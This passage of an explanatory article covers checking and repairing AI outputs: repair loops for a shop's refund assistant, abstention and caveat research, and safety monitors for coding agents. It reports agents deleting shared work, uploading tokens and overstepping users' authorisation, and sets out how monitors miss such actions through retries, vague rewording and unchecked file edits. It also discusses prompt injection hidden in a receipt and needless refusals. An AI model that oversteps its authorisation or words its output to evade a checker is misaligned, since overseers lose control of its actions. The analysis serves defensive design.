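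The corrupted settings are artificial, but a business could create a similar problem by accident. If the shop's repair prompt still contained February's policy with its 60-day window, the repairer would keep changing correct messages into wrong ones. Better checking wouldn't prevent the damage. In another test, the verifier's miss rate and false-alarm rate added up to only about 20%, but five forced repairs still reduced the share of right answers from 72.7% to 9.7%.

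The stopping rule failed badly with Llama, whose verdicts were barely better than chance. The method estimated the verifier's false-alarm rate without labelled answers and put it at 7.7%, but the true rate was 60.9%. It therefore treated false alarms as evidence of errors and repaired good answers. The fallback, which doesn't use such estimates, keeps the best version so far and replaces it only if a new one gets at least five more accepting votes out of eight. In all seven settings where the researchers tried it, the fallback did at worst about two points below no repair. They had chosen the margin of five using those same settings, so it might do a little worse elsewhere.

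The shop can avoid Llama's problem by labelling drafts before and after repair. Wu and colleagues used at most 300 such pairs. The good drafts in the shop's sample should be ones that its verifier wrongly rejected. Each repair prompt should include the verifier's actual reason for rejection, because a false reason may do more damage than a neutral request to revise. If the verifier checks the draft against only clause 4 of the policy and rejects the correct "8 working days", a repairer that follows its reason will change the 8 to 5.

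### Retry limits and unchecked corrections

Handschuh and colleagues use a simpler stopping rule, which needs no error rates. The software numbers and records each attempt, and stops at a fixed maximum or when the checker returns the same message twice in a row. Repetition suggests that the repairer can't fix the error or that the checker is rejecting something correct, and either way another attempt is unlikely to help. But the software compares each message only with the previous one. If one repair fixes the refund window and breaks the payment time, and the next does the reverse, only the maximum will end the loop. The shop's software should therefore compare each failure with all earlier ones for that draft.

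Another approach is to repair a draft only when it has several failures. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CCA that turns long instructions into a list of rules and has a model write programs to check some of them. If the programs find at least two violations in a draft, a model receives the draft and the violations and makes small edits. The threshold of two is meant to keep one false alarm from triggering a repair. That may suit answers that must follow dozens of similarly important rules, but in the shop a draft whose only fault was an unauthorised €240 would go out as written. The shop avoids this by holding a draft after any single failure.

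Qi and colleagues claim that correction can "never silently break an otherwise-correct response", but their procedure can do this because it replaces the draft whenever the corrected text isn't empty and doesn't run the checking programs again. This guards against empty replies but not against other bad repairs. The repairer might remove a required phrase along with a prohibited one, or spoil a correct answer by acting on two false alarms. The instruction to make only small edits reduces this risk but isn't enforced.

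We can't tell from these results how often correction breaks a right answer. On 1,899 tasks with the model Kimi K2.5, the full system passed 406, and a version without correction passed 382. Correction ran on about 62% of tasks, or nearly 1,200. The net gain of 24 could mean that it fixed 24 answers and broke none, or that it fixed 60 and broke 36. Researchers would need to grade each draft before and after its own correction to find out. Running the checking programs again on the corrected text would remove some of the damage and take almost no compute.

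### Why errors slip through on later attempts

Checking every repaired draft again is much safer than trusting the repair, but later passes are less reliable than first-time passes. This table follows the shop's 1,000 drafts, using the 20% miss rate, the 10% false-alarm rate and the assumed repair rates. It treats every check as independent:

| Check | Drafts checked | Passed | Bad among those passed | Still rejected |
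|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 1,000 | 830 | 20 (2.4%) | 170 |
| After one repair | 170 | 122 | 8.9 (7.3%) | 48 |
| After two repairs | 48 | 30 | 3.7 (12%) | 18 |
| After three repairs | 18 | 11 | 1.5 (14%) | 7 |

The verifier is equally accurate at every check, but the drafts that reach the later checks are worse. 10% of first drafts are bad, compared with 38% of drafts that have been repaired twice. Three rounds of repair would therefore increase the number of bad drafts released from 20 to 34, but about 149 customers would get a good reply instead of a refusal.

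If an error costs the shop €10 and a refusal costs €4, the second round would save about €85 and the third about €28, before the cost of the calls. These savings depend on the fix rate staying constant. If it fell to 10% in the second round, that round would save only €17, and nearly a third of the drafts that then passed would be bad. The shop could reasonably start with a limit of two repairs and adjust it after measuring its own rates.

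The true figures may be worse, because the verifier's errors aren't random. The loop ends at the first version that passes, whether that version is good or contains an error the verifier can't detect. Each new attempt is another chance to produce such an error, and the feedback can make one more likely by showing the generator what the verifier flags. If the verifier flags "60 days", the generator might write "our extended refund window", which is just as wrong but harder to compare with the policy. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because vague wording is one way to remove the flagged words.

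Wu and colleagues found that in the corrupted Qwen 3B setting, repair turned a right answer into a wrong one at some point in 55% of cases. The verifier accepted 24% of these wrong answers by majority vote.

A final check can catch some of the errors that remain after repair. It needs a different verifier, which reads the finished draft and the trusted material but none of the earlier verdicts. This verifier's findings must never go back to the generator, because the next version could then adapt to it as well. A draft that fails the final check should therefore go to staff or be replaced with a refusal.

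With a limit of two repairs, about 13 of the 152 repaired drafts that pass would be bad. A second verifier with the same error rates would catch 10 of them if its errors were independent of the first's. With the correlation that Kohli measured between models on another task, it would catch about 6 and wrongly hold 8 or 9 good drafts. At the shop's usual prices, the benefit barely exceeds the cost of the extra refusals. If an error cost €100, the same check would save over €500. The shop should reserve the second check for repaired drafts in which an error would be expensive.

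### Repairing the coffee machine reply

The first draft approved €240 without sign-off, gave a 60-day refund window and included the planted link. The repair could go like this:

1. The software runs all ten checks and records the three failures. The unlisted link suggests an injection, so it discards the whole draft and alerts staff to the receipt.
2. It starts a new session with the shop's instructions, the policy, the customer's request and the order record. It leaves out the receipt's text, the old draft and the generator's earlier reasoning.
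3. A program adds two notes: refunds over €200 need sign-off, so the decision must be "awaiting sign-off", and the refund window is 30 days from purchase. Both notes use the shop's own wording. They don't quote the old draft, because the quotation could bring planted text back in.
4. The generator writes a new reply with the right decision and the right window. It adds, "If our staff approve the refund, you will have your €240 within 5 working days."
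5. All ten checks run again, and the check on policy statements fails. Clause 9 allows up to 3 more working days for approval. The first draft didn't contain this error, so rechecking only the three original failures would have missed it.
6. The failure affects one sentence and there is no sign of another injection, so an edit is enough. The software states the problem and asks for a replacement sentence. The generator writes, "If our staff approve the refund, you will have your €240 within 8 working days of your request." A program inserts it and leaves everything else unchanged.
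7. The ten checks run a third time, and the draft passes. As it has had two repairs and concerns €240, a fresh verifier also reads it. If either check had failed, the software would have stopped there and given staff the draft with the list of failures.
8. The customer receives the message, and the refund goes to a member of staff for approval. No money moves until that person decides.

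## Refusing, or answering with stated uncertainty

The coffee machine reply needed two repairs and then a decision by staff. Other drafts never pass the check, because nobody can supply the missing evidence or the repair attempts run out. The shop can then refuse in full, send a partial answer without the failed claim, add a specific caveat, or ask the customer for the missing fact or document.

| Response | Failures it suits | Failures it doesn't suit |
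|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | A request that the rules prohibit; a leaked secret or an obeyed injection that a fresh draft doesn't remove; any serious failure left after the last repair | One unsupported detail in an otherwise good reply |
| Partial answer | A claim that the documents contradict or don't mention, if the rest makes sense without it | A claim that qualifies the rest, such as the need for staff approval; any draft that an injection may have shaped |
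| Specific caveat | A claim that the documents don't settle | A broken rule, a leaked secret, an obeyed injection, or a claim that the documents contradict |
| Question | A missing fact that the customer can prove, such as the purchase date | A fact in the order record; permission that only staff can give |

A caveat lowers the reader's confidence in a statement, so it helps only when the harm would come from believing something that might be false. If the assistant pays out €240 and adds that it may have lacked the authority, the money is still gone. Revealing another customer's address is still a leak if the message warns that the address may be out of date, and a planted link still works with a warning beside it. A caveat would also be wrong for the 60-day claim. The policy gives 30 days, so "the window may be 60 days" would present a known error as an open question.

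### Good and bad versions for the coffee machine

Each response fits slightly different circumstances:

| Response and circumstances | Good version | Bad version |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal: the receipt is full of planted instructions and every draft has failed | "I can't decide your refund request here, so I've passed it to our staff. They haven't approved or declined it yet. They will email you within 2 working days." | "Our policy doesn't allow this refund." |
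| Partial answer: the customer also asked about return postage, which the policy doesn't mention | "If our staff approve the refund, you will have your €240 within 8 working days of your request. Our policy doesn't cover return postage, so I've asked them about it." | "You will have your €240 within 8 working days of your request." |
| Specific caveat: he bought the machine in a physical store and the date on the receipt is illegible | "You can get a refund within 30 days of purchase. I couldn't read the date on your receipt, so I can't confirm that you are still within that time." | "I may be wrong about some of this, but your refund is approved." |
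| Question: the same purchase, and he may have other proof | "Could you send a bank statement that shows when you paid for the coffee machine? Please cover up your other payments." | "Could you provide more information?" |

The bad refusal gives a false reason, and a customer who believes it may give up on a refund that the policy allows. The bad partial answer deletes "if our staff approve", which turns the sentence into a promise. The bad caveat could apply to any part of the reply, and the reply still approves the refund. The good caveat and the good question would work well in the same message.

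### Deleting claims until the rest meet a target

A partial answer needs a rule for how doubtful a claim must be before the software deletes it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, derived one from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets thresholds from labelled past cases. The operator chooses the share of answers that may contain a wrong claim, written α. The method, called conformal factuality, then works as follows:

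1. Collect n past answers, split each into claims, and have people label every claim as right or wrong.
2. Score each claim for how likely it is to be right. One of the scoring methods they tested has the model answer the question five more times and counts how often the claim comes back.
3. For each past answer, note the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim. A threshold at that score would have removed every wrong claim in the answer.
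4. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that doesn't score above the threshold, and merge the rest into a text.

Suppose the shop labels nine past messages and wants at least 80% of its messages to be free of wrong claims, so α is 0.2. The highest-scoring wrong claims in the nine messages have scores of 0, 0, 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, where 0 means that the message had no wrong claims. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.70. With a target of 90%, it would be 0.90. A new message then changes like this:

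| Claim in the new message | Score | Target of 80% | Target of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| You bought the coffee machine 24 days ago | 0.98 | Keep | Keep |
| The refund window is 30 days | 0.95 | Keep | Keep |
| Staff must approve refunds over €200 | 0.85 | Keep | Delete |
| Return postage is free | 0.60 | Delete | Delete |

The method works because the new message's highest-scoring wrong claim is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order, provided the message is like the other nine. The claim therefore has an 80% chance of landing in one of the first eight places, where the threshold removes it. A 95% target would require a tenth score, but there are only nine, so the software would have to delete every claim. The shop would need at least 19 labelled messages for a 95% target and 99 for a 99% target.

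The higher target also removes the true claim about staff approval, which the customer needs. The guarantee doesn't count this as an error because it covers only whether the remaining claims are right. An empty message would therefore meet it, and so would a misleading message made up of true sentences.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of wrong claims, and removing about half of the claims raised that to around 80%. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average result was close to the target, but the standard deviation between splits was about 9 points. Each split used 25 answers to set the threshold and 25 to test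 it. With so few answers for setting the threshold, an operator who aims for 80% could easily get 70%, although some of this variation comes from the small test sets.

#### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, the labelled answers used to set the threshold. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption by setting thresholds with claims by GPT-4 and applying them to answers by the smaller Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could then fall below the target, especially on maths problems. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. This was a severe test, because they kept only false claims that a model classified as something it could have written.

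Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration cases brought results back to the target, but it raised the threshold so far that many more answers had no claims left. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of answers with at least one claim left, and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.

They also found that a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as general language models. They say the small model uses over 100 times less computation, though their own estimates show it using about 29 times less than a single call to gpt-oss-20b, the language model they compare it with.

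A model can stop matching its calibration cases even when only its settings change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the tasks the same for eight small models but varied their numerical precision, which operators lower to save memory, and their temperature, which controls how random the wording is. Tests that used the same settings throughout substantially overstated how reliable the models were after the settings changed.

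The shop could use conformal factuality to decide which minor details to leave out of long replies. It should exempt from removal any claim that another claim depends on, and reset the threshold whenever it retests the verifier. The method's guarantee wouldn't hold against an attacker.

### What abstention methods do to errors

Much of the recent research concerns full refusal, usually called abstention, on factual questions. A method can reduce errors by answering fewer questions, so each result needs to include both coverage, the share of questions answered, and the share of those answers that are wrong. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers,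 but the second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% it was surest of.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared methods at equal coverage. Three of the methods train the model itself to say "I don't know". One of them, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The alternative leaves the decision to a separate filter, in this case a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether its answer is right. The table gives averages over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions:

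| Trained method | Questions answered | Wrong answers: trained method | Wrong answers: filter on the original model | Wrong answers: filter after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 42.7% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 55.8% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Even on the original model, the filter beat two of the trained methods. It lost to TruthRL, mainly because TruthRL's training had also improved the answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model for accuracy alone and then applied the filter, it did slightly better than TruthRL on average and won 17 of 27 comparisons.

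A filter is also easier to adjust, because the operator only has to move a threshold. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. The shop probably can't read the internal activity of a model it rents, but it could use a filter that samples several answers and measures whether they agree in meaning. That filter did almost as well as TruthRL, with 27.4% of its answers wrong at the same coverage.

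A better filter can let a model answer more questions with fewer errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes a selector trained to judge the answers of a model with 14 billion parameters. Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, the selector raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, without recalibrating the selector, the model answered only 9.5% and got 43.0% of those wrong, which was worse under the paper's scoring than never answering.

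Abstention saves more money when the model is often wrong. The self-questioning prompts that Şenol tried would have slightly raised the shop's costs on a test where models already got 87% right. He also tried them with five models on 300 short factual questions. Wrong answers fell from 41.2% of all questions to 27.4%, while right answers fell only from 58.8% to 55.6%. At the shop's prices, the cost per 100 questions would drop from €412 to €342.

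All these tests used questions without documents, unlike the shop's checks.

### How people read stated uncertainty

A caveat is useful only if it makes readers more careful about the statements that are likely to be wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with access to answers from a fictional AI search engine. First-person caveats such as "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. Participants' own answers became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal caveats such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

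Small changes of wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | Share of cases in which people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The reported percentages are all multiples of four, so each opening probably had about 25 judgements. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could then come from just four judgements. The difference between 4% and 96% is clearly real, so a model's choice of words can largely decide whether people use its answer.

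Those words often don't match the model's accuracy. When the same researchers prompted models to express their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers can pick up on a model's uncertainty. They had 301 people in the United States estimate the chance that answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were right. They also recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer, which the participants couldn't see. Given one right and one wrong answer, that probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only about 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

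Other participants read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and their confidence rose with the certainty of the wording. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The shop should therefore keep a reply short when it states uncertainty, since a long explanation could cancel out the caveat.

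Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In those ratings, people's confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is only a simulation, because nobody in the study used a system whose wording always matched.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve the participants' own answers to multiple-choice questions. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to correct a doubtful answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues did find that answers improved, so the benefit probably depends on whether readers can act on a warning. The customer with the illegible receipt, for example, may have a bank statement to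 check.

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may express doubt differently. But the shop doesn't have to rely on the generator's tone, because its software can add a caveat only when a check returns "cannot tell", in wording the shop has tested on customers, as Kim, Liao and colleagues advise. Staff can then take a sample of claims with caveats and a sample without, and mark each claim as right or wrong. If 3% of the claims with caveats are wrong and 2% of those without, the caveats are mostly making customers doubt correct claims.

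### Needless refusal and partial help

Abstention methods withhold many good answers. In the test where models answered 87% of questions correctly, Şenol checked how the same model answered each withheld question when it was required to answer. On average, 31% of those answers were wrong and 69% were right. If questions had been withheld at random, only about 13% of the answers would have been wrong, so the method did pick out questions the models were more likely to get wrong. Still, customers would have lost about two good answers for every error avoided.

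That ratio may be somewhat unreliable. When asked directly, eight of the eleven models scored between 89.0% and 89.2%, including the small Mistral 7B as well as GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet. Models of such different ability should differ by more than that. Wrong answer keys or a fault in the set-up may have limited the scores, in which case some of the recorded errors weren't really errors.

Models also refuse requests that look dangerous. OpenAI changed how it trains for these cases in August 2025, with the release of GPT-5. Its earlier models learned to either comply or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The new method, safe-completion training, is based on the answer instead. It penalises answers that break the safety policy according to how serious the violation is, and rewards answers within the policy according to how helpful they are. A refusal can also receive some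 reward if it includes a reason and a safe alternative. For example, somebody who asks about the chemistry of fireworks might get the general principles without quantities or instructions.

OpenAI reported that the new training made answers safer and more helpful, especially for requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose, and that the remaining failures were less severe. The company was testing its own models, and the method deals with dangerous information rather than false claims. But the same approach suits the shop, whose software should withhold the part of an answer that fails the check and send whatever is still correct and useful.

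#### Refusing by default when the stakes are high

Şenol compares abstention to a doctor referring a patient to a specialist because the evidence is insufficient. The comparison is a good argument for refusing by default in medicine or law, where a confident wrong answer can stop someone from looking further and some of the harm is permanent. Few operators could label enough bad drafts to show that their verifier almost never misses a dangerous one.

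However, the referral helps because the specialist then sees the patient. Suppose a parent asks at night what to do after giving a child a double dose of medicine, and the system replies only that it can't give medical advice. The parent may wait until morning or guess. That delay could do as much harm as a wrong answer, but a count of the system's errors wouldn't include it. High stakes increase the potential harm from refusing as well as from answering wrongly, so they don't settle the choice on their own.

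The best default depends mainly on whether a qualified person can take over in time. If so, the system should refuse and hand the case over at once. If not, it should give whatever the approved documents support, such as the leaflet's instruction to call a poison centre after an overdose, and withhold only its own judgement about the child. An operator who can offer neither a qualified person nor a reliable document shouldn't use the system for such questions.

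The coffee machine is a comparatively easy case because staff can take over within days and a short delay does the customer little harm. For the shop, refusing to pay automatically but still answering the rest of the message is better than paying automatically or refusing to answer at all.

### What a refusal should disclose

A customer who gets a refusal needs to know which part of his request the system hasn't answered, whether anyone has approved or declined anything, what he can do, and who will handle the request and when. He also needs a true reason, in terms he can use. If he reads "I couldn't read the date on your receipt", he knows what to send. If the cause was an instruction planted in the attachment, "I couldn't process the attachment safely" is enough. The message shouldn't accuse him, since he may not know that the instruction is there.

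The refusal should never quote the rejected text. The software held the draft back, so the customer hasn't read it. If the refusal includes the words "can't confirm that you have 60 days to return items", he reads the claim that the check was meant to stop, and he may remember the 60 days better than the doubt. Quoting a leaked secret or a harmful link does as much damage as releasing the draft.

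A quotation in the refusal could also carry a planted line back to the generator, which reads the refusal before writing its next reply, or to an AI assistant that reads the customer's messages for them. Explaining exactly what failed would help an attacker adjust their next attempt.

For these reasons, a model shouldn't write the refusal from the rejected draft. The shop can write a few fixed messages in advance and have a program fill in the order number, the missing document and the date by which staff will reply, all from trusted records. Staff still need the rejected draft and the list of failed checks to decide the case. The software can show them the draft as plain text, with links disabled and a warning not to paste it into another AI tool because it may contain planted instructions.

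## A deployed case: checking a coding agent's actions before they run

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked for permission before each change or command. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic feared that many had stopped reading them. Anthropic's staff had seen the agent delete shared work after misreading an instruction, upload an engineer's access token and try to alter a production database. In March 2026 the company released auto mode, in which a second model checks proposed actions for danger before they run. This section treats the proposed action as the draft.

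### From proposed action to fallback

Suppose a user writes "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and proposes a command to delete several. The command then goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules apply first. The user or an administrator can list commands that the software must always block, always allow or always bring to a person. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code.
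2. Some actions skip the model check. In the original design, these were reading and searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control.
3. Everything else, including the deletion, goes to the verifier's first stage. This answers only yes or no, and its prompt tells it to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the first stage allows the action, it runs. Otherwise a second stage reads the same material, reasons about it and makes the final decision.
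5. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block.
6. After 3 denials in a row or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the session.

Auto mode should block this deletion, because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

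Anthropic's documentation sets out an order of priority for the verifier's rules. Hard denials, such as the rule against sending private data outside, apply whatever the user wants. Softer rules cover destructive actions such as a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. A listed exception or a user's request for that exact action can override a softer rule. For example, a user can authorise a force-push by saying "force-push this branch", but a general request such as "clean up the repo" isn't enough.

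In practice, the user's words strongly influence auto mode's verdicts. *Ajar* (2026), an independent test of several agent defences, had Claude Code propose tool calls that the researchers had chosen, and recorded auto mode's verdicts. When the researchers put the instruction for a call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. To test how auto mode judged the calls themselves, they had to move the instruction to the system prompt.

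The refund assistant's user is the customer, so the sign-off limit would have to be a hard denial or, better, a fixed rule that runs before the model.

### What the verifier reads

Auto mode's verifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or tool results. Like Chrome's User Alignment Critic, it therefore doesn't see a web page that may have misled the agent. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent couldn't talk the verifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user had already approved something.

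Anthropic also tried showing the verifier the agent's prose and the tool results, which made it worse at judging overeager actions (those that go beyond what the user authorised). When shown only the tool calls, the verifier had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic didn't publish figures for this comparison, and its set of real overeager actions had only 52 cases, so a small difference between the versions could easily be chance.

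The chosen inputs leave out some useful evidence. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel a particular job, the verifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the right one or guessed. Anthropic accepts this in return for better resistance to injection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the verifier now receives some of the missing evidence, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command could discard unsaved work. This is similar to giving the shop's verifier a date and a price without the text of the receipt.

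The verifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the agent follows. The software ignores auto mode settings that come with a repository, because somebody could use them to loosen the rules. But a CLAUDE.md file can also come with a repository, so a team should review changes to it as carefully as changes to the permission rules.

When the agent delegates work to a helper agent, its instructions to the helper take the place of the user's message, so everything in them looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the helper starts, while it is still clear that the task came from the agent. It also checks the helper's work before the result goes back to the agent.

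### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured the two stages on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only the actions the first stage flagged, so it can only turn a block into a pass. That lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate. Here it removed about 95% of the false alarms, but also let through about 11% of the overeager actions the first stage had caught.

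Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the agent's actions are dangerous, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous. On average, the first stage alone would miss about 0.7 of them and block about 850 harmless actions, while both stages together would miss 1.7 and block 40. Adding the second stage would therefore avoid about 800 needless blocks but let one more dangerous action through. That seems reasonable for ordinary coding, but not for commands that could destroy a production database.

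The 17% is also very uncertain, because it comes from nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The 5.7% comes from many more cases, but they were artificial and covered only data leaks.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the verifier had identified the danger but misread something the user said as permission. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the verifier treated this as consent to a force-push. Anthropic tried changing the prompt, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

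### Denials, retries and a reported change

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% adds up over a long task. If the verifier checks 200 harmless actions and its errors are independent, there is a 55% chance that it blocks at least one. Ending the session after every block would make auto mode useless for long work. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to proceed.

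But retries give a dangerous action more chances to pass. If errors were independent, a check that misses 17% of dangerous actions would let through at least one of 20 such attempts 98% of the time.

Claude Almanac's *Auto mode*, an unofficial copy of the documentation, adds that any allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials, so the limit of 20 is the one that matters for an agent that mixes blocked attempts with ordinary work. Fixed limits are cruder than Wu and colleagues' stopping rule, but they don't require estimating error rates.

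*Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page of notes by an outside user, reports that retries changed with version 2.1.280 on 22 September 2026, and that auto mode now "denies once and explains why" when the safety check declines an action. Anthropic (2026) lists no matching addition or change in its release notes for that day, although the change could have been a bug fix. In its October documentation, Anthropic still explains how to let the agent retry a denied action, and in its product update of 22 October it says that the agent looks for another route after a block.

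So the agent evidently doesn't stop after one denial. The report may refer to a narrower case in the documentation, in which Claude Code denies an action because the verifier returned no verdict. This happens when a separate safety check refuses the verifier's request or the software can't read the verifier's answer.

### Auto mode and human approval

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans, and later release notes extended this to every plan. To support the decision, it published an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They did coding work in an environment built for the study and knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. Auto mode judged the same commands:

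| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding a tester's review to auto mode would have stopped only 6 more commands. The testers also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

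The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, so developers protecting their own systems might read more carefully. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89% shouldn't be applied to borderline actions, where auto mode has the most trouble telling what the user has allowed. The experiment also doesn't compare false alarms.

Anthropic commissioned the study and published it in the announcement of the new default, so it had an interest in the result. A gap of 75 points is too large to attribute to small design choices, but a replication by someone with no commercial interest would be useful.

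The study is best read as a comparison with people who click through repeated requests. People seem to pay more attention to other kinds of decision. In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. The shop's staff could probably consider a few refunds over €200 properly each day, but if they had to approve every reply, they would soon be clicking through them as the testers did.

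Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

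### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a far higher miss rate, 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The researchers wrote 128 requests for four kinds of task: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. The user's aim was always clear, but the requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers labelled each as within or beyond what the user had authorised.

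Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts behind the paper's rates. Together, the two sources imply the following split:

| | Unauthorised actions | Of these, blocked | Authorised actions | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the verifier reviewed | 91 | 27 | 69 | 22 |
| File edits it never received | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 142 | 27 | 111 | 22 |

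Auto mode blocked 19.0% of the unauthorised actions and 19.8% of the authorised ones, so on these requests users couldn't tell from a block whether the action was authorised. The rates were still close when file edits were left out. The verifier blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 31.9% of the authorised ones.

The file edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without checking them because version control makes them easy to review. That is sensible for source code, but some project files record the state of a job or a service, and editing one can have the same effect as a command the verifier would have checked. The agent often made such edits when the usual command wasn't available. When the task was to delete old build files, the miss rate was 92.9%.

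The other 64 misses reflect how hard the requests were. The researchers deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so the verifier had to work out which ones the user meant, often without the tool results that would have shown this. It seems to have judged actions by how dangerous they looked. Its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones, and its miss rate was highest, at 94.4%, when the request concerned a single object.

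Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads differ. They describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, but it comes from the 52 selected cases. Neither figure estimates how often auto mode misses a dangerous action in ordinary use. The 81% is a good warning about vague requests with several possible targets. It dates from April, before Anthropic gave the verifier more information about repositories, so a new test might give a better result.

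### Codex Auto-review and the injection tests

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check called Auto-review, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. When Codex requests an action outside those limits, a separate Codex agent approves or denies it.

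In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox, and Auto-review checks the other 720 and denies 7. Codex finds a safer alternative in 4 of these cases and asks the user in the other 3, so the user is interrupted 3 times instead of 720. As in Claude Code, repeated denials stop the agent.

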